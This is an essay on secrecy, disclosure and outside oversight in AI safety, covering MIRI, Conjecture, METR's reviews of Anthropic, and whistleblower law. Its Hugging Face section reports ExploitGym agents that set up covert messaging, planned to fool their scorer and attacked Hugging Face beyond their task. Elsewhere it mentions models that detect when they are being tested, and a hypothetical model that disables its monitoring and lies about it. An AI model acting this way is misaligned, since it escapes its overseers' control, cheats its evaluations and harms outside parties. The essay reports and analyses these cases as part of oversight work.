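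Most of Soares's other reasons had little to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and few outsiders had found MIRI's earlier results useful. Researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, because they did not have to judge whether an idea was safe before having it. Soares expected the drawbacks to be less outside feedback, more difficulty in hiring and less help for other researchers, and he thought donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved support.

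Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's decision to keep research private was useful "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences. Some data came two years later, when Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about, an attempt to find a foundation for safe AI outside current machine learning, had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory.

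Many open research projects fail too, so secrecy may not have caused this failure. But if the theory had a flaw, an outside critic might have found it before MIRI had spent three years on the work. Money was less of a problem than Soares had feared. By late December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. A few large donors were willing to trust MIRI, while smaller ones had less information to judge it by. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one reader asked it to describe its harmless projects and to give at least the working hours, type and current status of the dangerous ones. An employee replied that people overestimate how much MIRI withheld because of danger, and that it avoids detailed accounts mainly to stay free to try unusual things.

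By then MIRI had changed direction. Malo (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI had given up outreach in 2018, but it now put much of its effort into policy and public argument, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book makes the case for stopping without revealing any of the old secret research, so MIRI evidently did not need that research to explain why it was worried.

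Conjecture, a London AI company, published a more detailed policy in 2022. It covered only information that could speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and explicitly excluded information that would merely embarrass the company. Every project had one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What the policy required |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | A written list of everyone who knows, including the company's information hazard coordinator |
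| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of another laboratory | A written list of the groups, and no posts on public forums |
| Public | Anyone | Before release, agreement from every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |

Conjecture kept the lists short because each extra person makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. Anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior leaders, would be dismissed. Staff who were asked directly also had to admit that they were following a policy of hiding things.

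Under Conjecture's policy, any employee could ask to make a project secret, and the coordinator, chief executive Connor Leahy, had to justify refusing. Lifting the secrecy was harder. Conjecture published the rules partly so that others could hold it to them, but it reviewed them in internal meetings, so outsiders couldn't learn from the reviews whether the rules worked. Leahy, like MIRI, later campaigned in public against the race to build superintelligence.

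In 2024, the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake urged people to keep almost all ideas about AI within small groups of trusted researchers. Leake argued that many more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, so even a safety idea will probably help the first group more. Leake also argued that a design for safe AI is only a few changes away from a design for unsafe AI. Leake admitted that there was no system for sharing ideas privately and advised people who lacked a trusted group to keep quiet. Leake still allowed people to publish arguments for stopping, as long as they left out technical insights.

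Most people who replied on LessWrong rejected the plea. Several said that AI companies already have far more ideas than they can test, so a new one is worth little until someone shows that it works. People outside the leading companies also tend to overestimate how original their ideas are, and those too frightened to test an idea never find out that it was useless. If these critics are right, speculation is fairly safe to publish, but experimental results, which a sceptic most needs to see, are more dangerous.

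### Reasons that outsiders cannot test

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, attacked this kind of secrecy in 2019. She described an organisation which held that human-level AI would probably arrive within 20 years, and that many of its reasons had to stay secret because they would help someone build it sooner. A colleague of hers said this would make a very good lie because nobody could disprove it.

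Taylor thought that incentives were distorting the beliefs of people who talked this way. She did not think most of them were consciously lying. A project attracts more money if success seems near, and a threat justifies more spending if it seems urgent. The US Air Force, for example, had exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles to get more of its own. Outsiders cannot correct for such pressures when people keep their reasons secret.

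Others replied that AI researchers who remembered earlier collapses in funding had the opposite incentive, to describe human-level AI as distant so they wouldn't encourage another bubble. AI has since advanced much faster than Taylor expected. This supports the forecasts but not the secrecy, since people can be right for bad reasons and outsiders in 2019 had no way to tell whether the reasons were good.

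A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, used the example of the two techniques that fit together to argue that silence is sometimes justified. He added that partial disclosure can mislead. If someone has five reasons for keeping quiet but can reveal only three, readers may think those three are the whole case and reject it.

One reply proposed a compromise in which a forecaster would publish her probabilities for when advanced AI will arrive, say what percentage of her reasoning she is withholding, and explain the rest. The employee mostly agreed. The proposal gives critics some reasoning to evaluate, but a statement such as "60% of my reasons are secret" is hard to interpret. It would be clearer to publish two probabilities, one using all her evidence and one using only what readers can see.

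Suppose a writer gives a 20% chance that AI will replace human AI researchers by 2030 based on public evidence, but 60% when she includes evidence she is keeping secret. The secret evidence raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:2, a sixfold increase, so it must be six times as likely to exist if AI will replace them by 2030 as if it won't. Readers can ask whether any single experiment is likely to be that informative, and those who don't trust her can use the 20% estimate.

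Other critics argue that secrecy slows safety research more than it slows the race to build powerful AI. Capabilities researchers are more numerous, get faster feedback from their experiments and have long built on one another's results. Safety researchers who stop sharing lose one of their few ways of keeping pace. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning. If later results had been shared only with people who were already experts that year, most of those who went on to improve the field could never have joined it. Safety research would likewise shut out most of its potential contributors if findings went only to people who are already trusted.

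The defenders' best counterexample is Claude Shannon, who worked out most of information theory by himself in the 1940s. If one insight can open up a field, leaking it might matter a great deal. Nobody knows whether alignment is that sort of problem, and people who hide their results are badly placed to find out, because someone who wrongly classifies harmless ideas as dangerous may do so for years without being corrected.

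Secrecy is a more serious problem when the people keeping secrets are also building the AI. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that companies will probably try to hide the first AI that matches the best human experts at every mental task. For some months, a few dozen people would then have to work out whether it was trustworthy. They would be in a hurry and have an incentive to believe that they had not taken any great risk. Even if the system did what they wanted, it could give them enormous power over everyone else.

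Kokotajlo once thought that openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could and that foreign governments would learn the important facts by spying. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. One reader doubted that American companies spy on one another as well as the Soviets spied on the United States. If they don't, an announcement could still speed up a domestic rival.

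He now wants companies to publish what their best internal systems can do and why they believe these systems are safe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. They would keep back the model weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy. This is a sensible division, because a terrorist could use the weights, while publishing a company's reasons for thinking it can control its model mainly helps people find mistakes in them.

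### One argument published five ways

Consider an invented researcher at a small safety group. She discovers that combining two published training techniques cuts the computing power needed for a given level of ability to an eighth. She wants the leading companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, and her argument has four premises:

1. The eightfold saving is real.
2. Companies will probably find it within a year.
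3. With it, they could train models that do most AI research on computers they already own.
4. Six months is long enough to prepare better monitoring for such models.

If the companies' computing power quadruples every year, an eightfold saving brings these models forward by 18 months, because 4<sup>1.5</sup> is 8.

If the researcher publishes everything, including the code, anyone with enough computers can check her result by repeating the experiment. But she also gives an 18-month advance to the companies she wants to slow down. Others may have found the same saving and kept quiet, in which case the least cautious discoverer decides for all of them. Full publication leaves no secrecy to abuse, but a researcher who wants credit for a discovery can easily persuade herself that publishing it is harmless. One warning sign would be that she consulted nobody outside her group before posting the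 code.

**She could instead publish the argument's structure without the technical detail.** She would give all four premises, the size of the saving and her evidence for the last three premises, but not name the techniques. Readers could then check the arithmetic and most of the argument, but they would have to take the factor of eight on trust. They would still be better placed than outsiders in the bird flu dispute, where the missing mutations were central to both sides' claims.

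She still has to be careful about hints. If there are 40 well-known training techniques, they form 780 pairs, and a large company could test every pair on small models. Saying "a combination of two published techniques" might therefore reveal the secret. Saying "an improvement in training" would help companies much less, while leaving readers only slightly less to assess. Readers could tell whether she was using danger as an excuse by looking at what else she left out. Her evidence that six months is long enough would not help anyone train a model, so danger could not be the reason for omitting it. Readers can apply the same test to the blacked-out passages in companies' risk reports.

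**Delay.** She could promise to publish the techniques on a fixed date, or as soon as another group reveals them. Readers would eventually be able to check everything, but the companies would have to decide before then. If she waits a year to explain a six-month pause, the pause will already be over. MIRI also recognised that waiting leaves other people less time to build on the result and may lead them to waste effort rediscovering it. Her reason for waiting starts to look weak if the date passes and she sets a new one without saying what has changed, or if a competitor publishes the method and she still won't release her data.

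Taylor suggested in 2019 that someone with a dangerous secret could show it to a person whom both they and their doubters trust. Here, a named reviewer could repeat the experiment and announce that the saving is real and roughly how large it is. Readers would then be judging the reviewer's competence and independence rather than the evidence. The candidates that Conjecture suggested for its panel, including Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, already took the danger from AI seriously. They were reasonable people to ask whether a result was safe to publish, but a company that doubts the danger would want one of its own experts to examine the result.

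The researcher and the reviewer should agree beforehand on what the reviewer may say. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that people who are told a secret by someone who thinks it dangerous should keep it even if they disagree, unless they already knew it or later discover it independently. This rule makes people more willing to share secrets, but it could stop a reviewer from explaining why the argument is wrong. She should at least be free to publish her verdict, including "I repeated the experiment and found no saving". A researcher who allows only favourable verdicts, or who won't say how many reviewers she approached, is probably misusing the arrangement.

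**Withhold.** Finally, she could say only that she knows something alarming and that the companies should stop. Readers could check her record but nothing about this claim. Abuse is hardest to detect here because an honest researcher and a fraud would say much the same thing. Possible signs of fraud include describing the secret as more alarming whenever she needs money, or refusing to say even what kind of event would prove her wrong. She could also keep the discovery to herself and call for a pause on public evidence alone, which would make a weaker case but one that readers could fully test.

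In this example, she would do best to publish the structure, ask a reviewer whom the companies trust to measure the saving, and set a date for releasing the rest. If the reviewer found that the saving was only twofold, the dangerous models would arrive six months early instead of 18, and she would have to tell the companies that her case for an immediate pause had weakened.

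## Letting outsiders check evidence that cannot be published

A trusted reviewer can repeat one secret experiment and announce the result, but a company that calls for a slowdown, or promises one, relies on much more evidence. This includes the scores of unreleased models, records of how much computing power each project gets, and transcripts of what its AI agents did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing all of this: some would help malicious actors, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. The two reasons are hard to separate because a training method that would help a rival might also speed up the race.

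Companies have tried four arrangements that let the public learn something from such evidence anyway, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | Who chooses what outsiders see | Who controls publication | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report with passages removed | The company | The company | What the company is willing to state in public |
| Outside review of a risk report | The company, though the reviewer can ask for more | The reviewer, subject to the company's redactions | Whether a specialist who read the fuller version found the argument sound |
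| Outside investigation of an incident | The company, which sets the scope and supplies the data | The investigator, subject to the company's redactions | What probably happened within that scope |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, as far as the company's permissions reach | The evaluators, subject to the company's redactions | Whether the company's claims fit its internal records |

### Risk reports with passages removed

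A risk report is a company's assessment of the dangers of its own models. Anthropic's August 2026 report was 186 pages long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. But he was presuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, and no reader of the public version could check that.

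*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. Disclosing this would hardly have helped a rival train a model, so the danger of publishing it is a poor explanation for leaving it out.

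California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

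Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model that might pose a systemic risk. They need only publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

Under both sets of rules, the company makes the initial decision about what to remove. California's requirement that companies keep the original could still discourage misleading cuts, because an investigator might compare it with the redacted version.

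### Adding an outside reviewer

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR commented on both the argument and the proposed redactions.

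Some of METR's verdicts have been unfavourable. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

METR agreed more with the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative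 than "less than two".

A reviewer can judge an argument well without knowing whether the evidence is complete. In a pilot review in October 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's verdict would depend on, but could not publish the answers. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR noted that some relevant evidence was not public and that it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to exclude it. A reader who trusts METR can accept its verdict on the reasoning, but still has to trust Anthropic's selection of evidence.

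### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimated that about 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into this way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

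METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to generate the flags, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was outside their task.

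Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

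It mattered that METR asked for more evidence. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff found by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out how incomplete these were, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 from a much broader search, some of which METR already had. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. If a tenth of the messages had come from agents whose transcripts were missing, about ten of these searches would have failed. METR concluded that it had transcripts for the agents that sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't leave out many transcripts through carelessness, but weaker evidence that it didn't withhold any deliberately, because it supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

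OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. A day before the agreement, METR published a list of questions that such an investigation should answer, so readers can see which ones this investigation left out.

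OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's published report. METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR could also say at the top of the report whether it had been made to leave out anything important that it could not describe, and it said it had not.

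OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day. OpenAI had drawn on METR's work in writing it, but METR had not seen it beforehand. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it said it had not intended to release. METR's reading of the transcripts supported the prototype's main role in the incident, since about 95% of the agents were copies of it. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. METR told readers that it had only OpenAI's word that the prototype was never meant for release.

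From OpenAI's account alone, outsiders could not have told which statements were confirmed. METR's count also gave the public a better idea of the attack's scale. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) contrasts that count with an earlier belief that only one or two agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also published its own timeline, and its date for cutting off the agents agreed with the transcripts. But the transcripts are not public, so readers cannot repeat METR's analysis. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also covered what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

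Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read), far more than three people could read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR caught several mistakes in the analysis, found that the model tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that it had lied. METR's counts are therefore probably more reliable than its account of why the agents acted as they did.

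### Evaluators inside the company

An investigator who arrives after an incident has to reconstruct it from whatever records the company kept. In September 2026, as the first step of his plan for pacing, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company permanently. They would check whether it followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

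On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR staff received company equipment, a place to work and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It had begun talks with Hugging Face as well.

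*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR may publish its conclusions and that Anthropic has no veto. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR can therefore announce that it has found a serious danger, but may be unable to show readers why it thinks so. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic still chooses what to include and omit.

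Other companies joined Anthropic in a looser promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which pledged them to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the Accord for advocating steps similar to Anthropic's and proposed making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation. The terms of access matter more than the pledge, because a company could work with an evaluator and still show it very little.

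### How fast Anthropic is moving

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed result so far of METR's work at Anthropic. The news agency AP (2026) reported the assessment's main finding on 5 November, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards.

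| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The figures cover tasks with clear right answers, and nobody knows how well they apply to messier work.

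Inside access affected the conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looks only at released models could still argue that the pace has barely changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models make that hard to defend. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

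However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can examine the index, but METR's judgement also rests on evidence they cannot see. Someone who cites "twice as fast" in a call to pause should mention this and also give the 1.4 figure.

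ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts METR's finding with Amodei's call for a slower pace. The contrast describes the year fairly, but it does not show that Anthropic broke a promise. METR measured growth since the previous October, and most of the acceleration came before Amodei made his call in September. The finding supports his claim that AI was speeding up AI research. METR would have to repeat the measurement to learn whether Anthropic has slowed down since his call.

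METR was midway through checking how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and had not reached any conclusion, when Anthropic dropped the check, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The check could have helped, because a company that promises to give safety research time to catch up would convince people more easily if outsiders could see how it used its computing power.

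### Testing a claim without going inside

Outsiders can test some company claims without permission because enough of the evidence is public. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. Sceptics suspected the company was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking benchmarks.

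In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find and assessed the claim separately for two steps of an attack. An attacker first has to discover a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It could not tell how much better the model was at discovering flaws. The number of newly recorded flaws had jumped after Anthropic gave organisations the model, but spending on the search had jumped too, and more spending would have turned up more flaws even with an older model.

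The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model directly. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on standard hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The restriction was therefore easier to justify by the danger of working exploits than by a large number of newly discovered flaws.

Anyone who doubts Epoch's conclusion can check the same public evidence, which nobody can do with METR's study of Anthropic. But the method works only once public evidence exists. Nobody could have used it in March to find out whether Anthropic had a dangerous model, and calls to pause often concern models that are still secret.

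### Where these checks are weakest

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR also disclosed that one member of the team studying Anthropic's pace had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

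METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. The law gives bank supervisors a right of access that the bank cannot revoke, whereas Anthropic granted access voluntarily and could withdraw it. The dropped check on computing power shows that a company can prevent outsiders from investigating a question without changing the published report.

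Dependence on access can also affect what evaluators write. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this had influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but stood by its conclusions. The tone of such a report is still likely to be gentler than the facts warrant, so readers should pay more attention to the numbers and the list of exclusions.

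METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the company, but leaves few colleagues able to catch a mistake. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers did not access anything sensitive.

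Very few organisations can do this work. METR investigated OpenAI's incident, reviewed Anthropic's reports and ran the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. If METR has a blind spot, it will affect all of these assessments, so several reports from METR provide less assurance than the same number from separate groups. Hiring is a bigger obstacle than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but people who understand frontier training well enough to question it can usually find work at the companies. The EU code allows for the shortage by letting a company go without outside evaluators if it has searched and found nobody qualified.

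Governments could reduce the dependence on goodwill by giving evaluators a legal right of entry, as Amodei now proposes. A quicker option would be for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, a suggestion Mowshowitz passes on from the journalist Kelsey Piper. Legislators would then not need the company's consent to read what METR read, and they could do so without publishing it. They would need help interpreting it, and METR's staff would be among the obvious people to ask.

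## Warning the public from inside an AI company

A subpoena or an evaluator's visit works best when somebody already knows what to ask for, and the people who know are usually the company's own staff. Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer finds that a new model switched off its monitoring software during ordinary work and then denied it. Her managers read the logs, decide it was a harmless glitch and continue training. She thinks training should stop until somebody understands what happened. The logs would help an outsider judge who is right, but she has signed a contract to keep them confidential.

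### The 2024 dispute over silence

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused anyway. After the story appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

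A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. It restricts people more than a confidentiality agreement, which covers secrets, because it can stop them from criticising the company even on the basis of public facts. It also makes silence hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether former employees who say nothing have no complaints or have signed an agreement.

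The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms, tolerate open criticism and create an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If such channels didn't exist or had failed, they wanted staff to be able to go public without punishment. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes California's SB 53 as a response to concerns raised by employees of these companies, but the law grants only part of what the signers wanted.

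### The choices open to an employee

The engineer could try any of the following, and would normally start at the top.

| Choice | What she may lawfully disclose | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | The logs, to people entitled to see them | Nothing, unless the company publishes the result |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company has authorised | Whatever the company lets the evaluator publish |
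| Regulator | Evidence of a legal violation or, for some staff, of a catastrophic danger | Little, until officials act or publish |
| Open letter | Her opinions and facts that are not confidential | Who signed, and any public reasons they give |
| Resignation with a public statement | The same as in an open letter | Her job, what she gave up and whether colleagues agree |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the act. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and must share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that a company could probably work out who sent a report, and that the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying.

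SB 53, which FindLaw reproduces, protects safety staff only when they go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate. It does not protect the engineer if she gives METR something the company has not cleared, even though an evaluator such as METR might understand the logs better than any official would.

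Whether she can go to a regulator depends on her job and on whether anyone has broken the law. California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government, and SB 53 created several new legal duties for AI developers. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the engineer's managers never reported the glitch, she may have reasonable cause to believe that they broke the law. Employees can also report a company for making misleading public statements about catastrophic risk. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely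 to report a suspected violation.

If her managers did everything the law requires, she has less protection. SB 53 then covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and nobody knows how broadly a court would read that phrase. The danger must also be specific and substantial, and it must result from a catastrophic risk, defined with the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. LawAI points out that a danger of 49 deaths would not qualify. Contractors get no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Early drafts of SB 53 were broader, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

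An employee who loses her job after a protected report can sue. Once she shows that the report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her, because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI thinks will not deter a company with revenue above $500 million. It is also unclear what a report would achieve, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

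California's SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who warns the public, even when the danger is imminent. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects public warnings in the areas of law it covers, if the danger is imminent or official channels have failed. An employee in California who publishes internal logs is relying on the company not to retaliate or on a judge to be sympathetic.

She could write or sign an open letter instead, as more than a thousand employees did with *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Signing with others makes it harder for a company to single anyone out. But hundreds of people from rival companies can agree only on a text that none of their employers would consider a leak, so the letter will rarely include what any one of them saw.

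### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be careful enough (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

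He also claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, from the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press "to sound sensible".

Coxon's evidence was his own testimony rather than documents. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that models now know when people are testing them and that this is an everyday part of working with them. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. His warning about Anthropic was therefore mainly a prediction.

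He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Critics said he had hardly had time to get to know the company. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that they also noticed that, 18 minutes before his first post, the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him. The timing shows that he planned his announcement, but planning it has no bearing on whether it was true.

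The resignation was unusual because people still working at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried. In the copy of his thread kept by The Code, he added that the plan, as far as there is one, is for AIs to become good enough at alignment training to align their successors.

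Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". On 13 September, the day after publishing his call for pacing, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, which Amodei's essay did not propose.

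The replies from colleagues confirm that senior safety researchers at Anthropic hold the belief Coxon described. But Hubinger's estimate covers about ten years, so it doesn't show that he expects disaster by the end of the 2020s. The belief was also no secret. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Outsiders still have to examine these people's arguments to know whether they are right.

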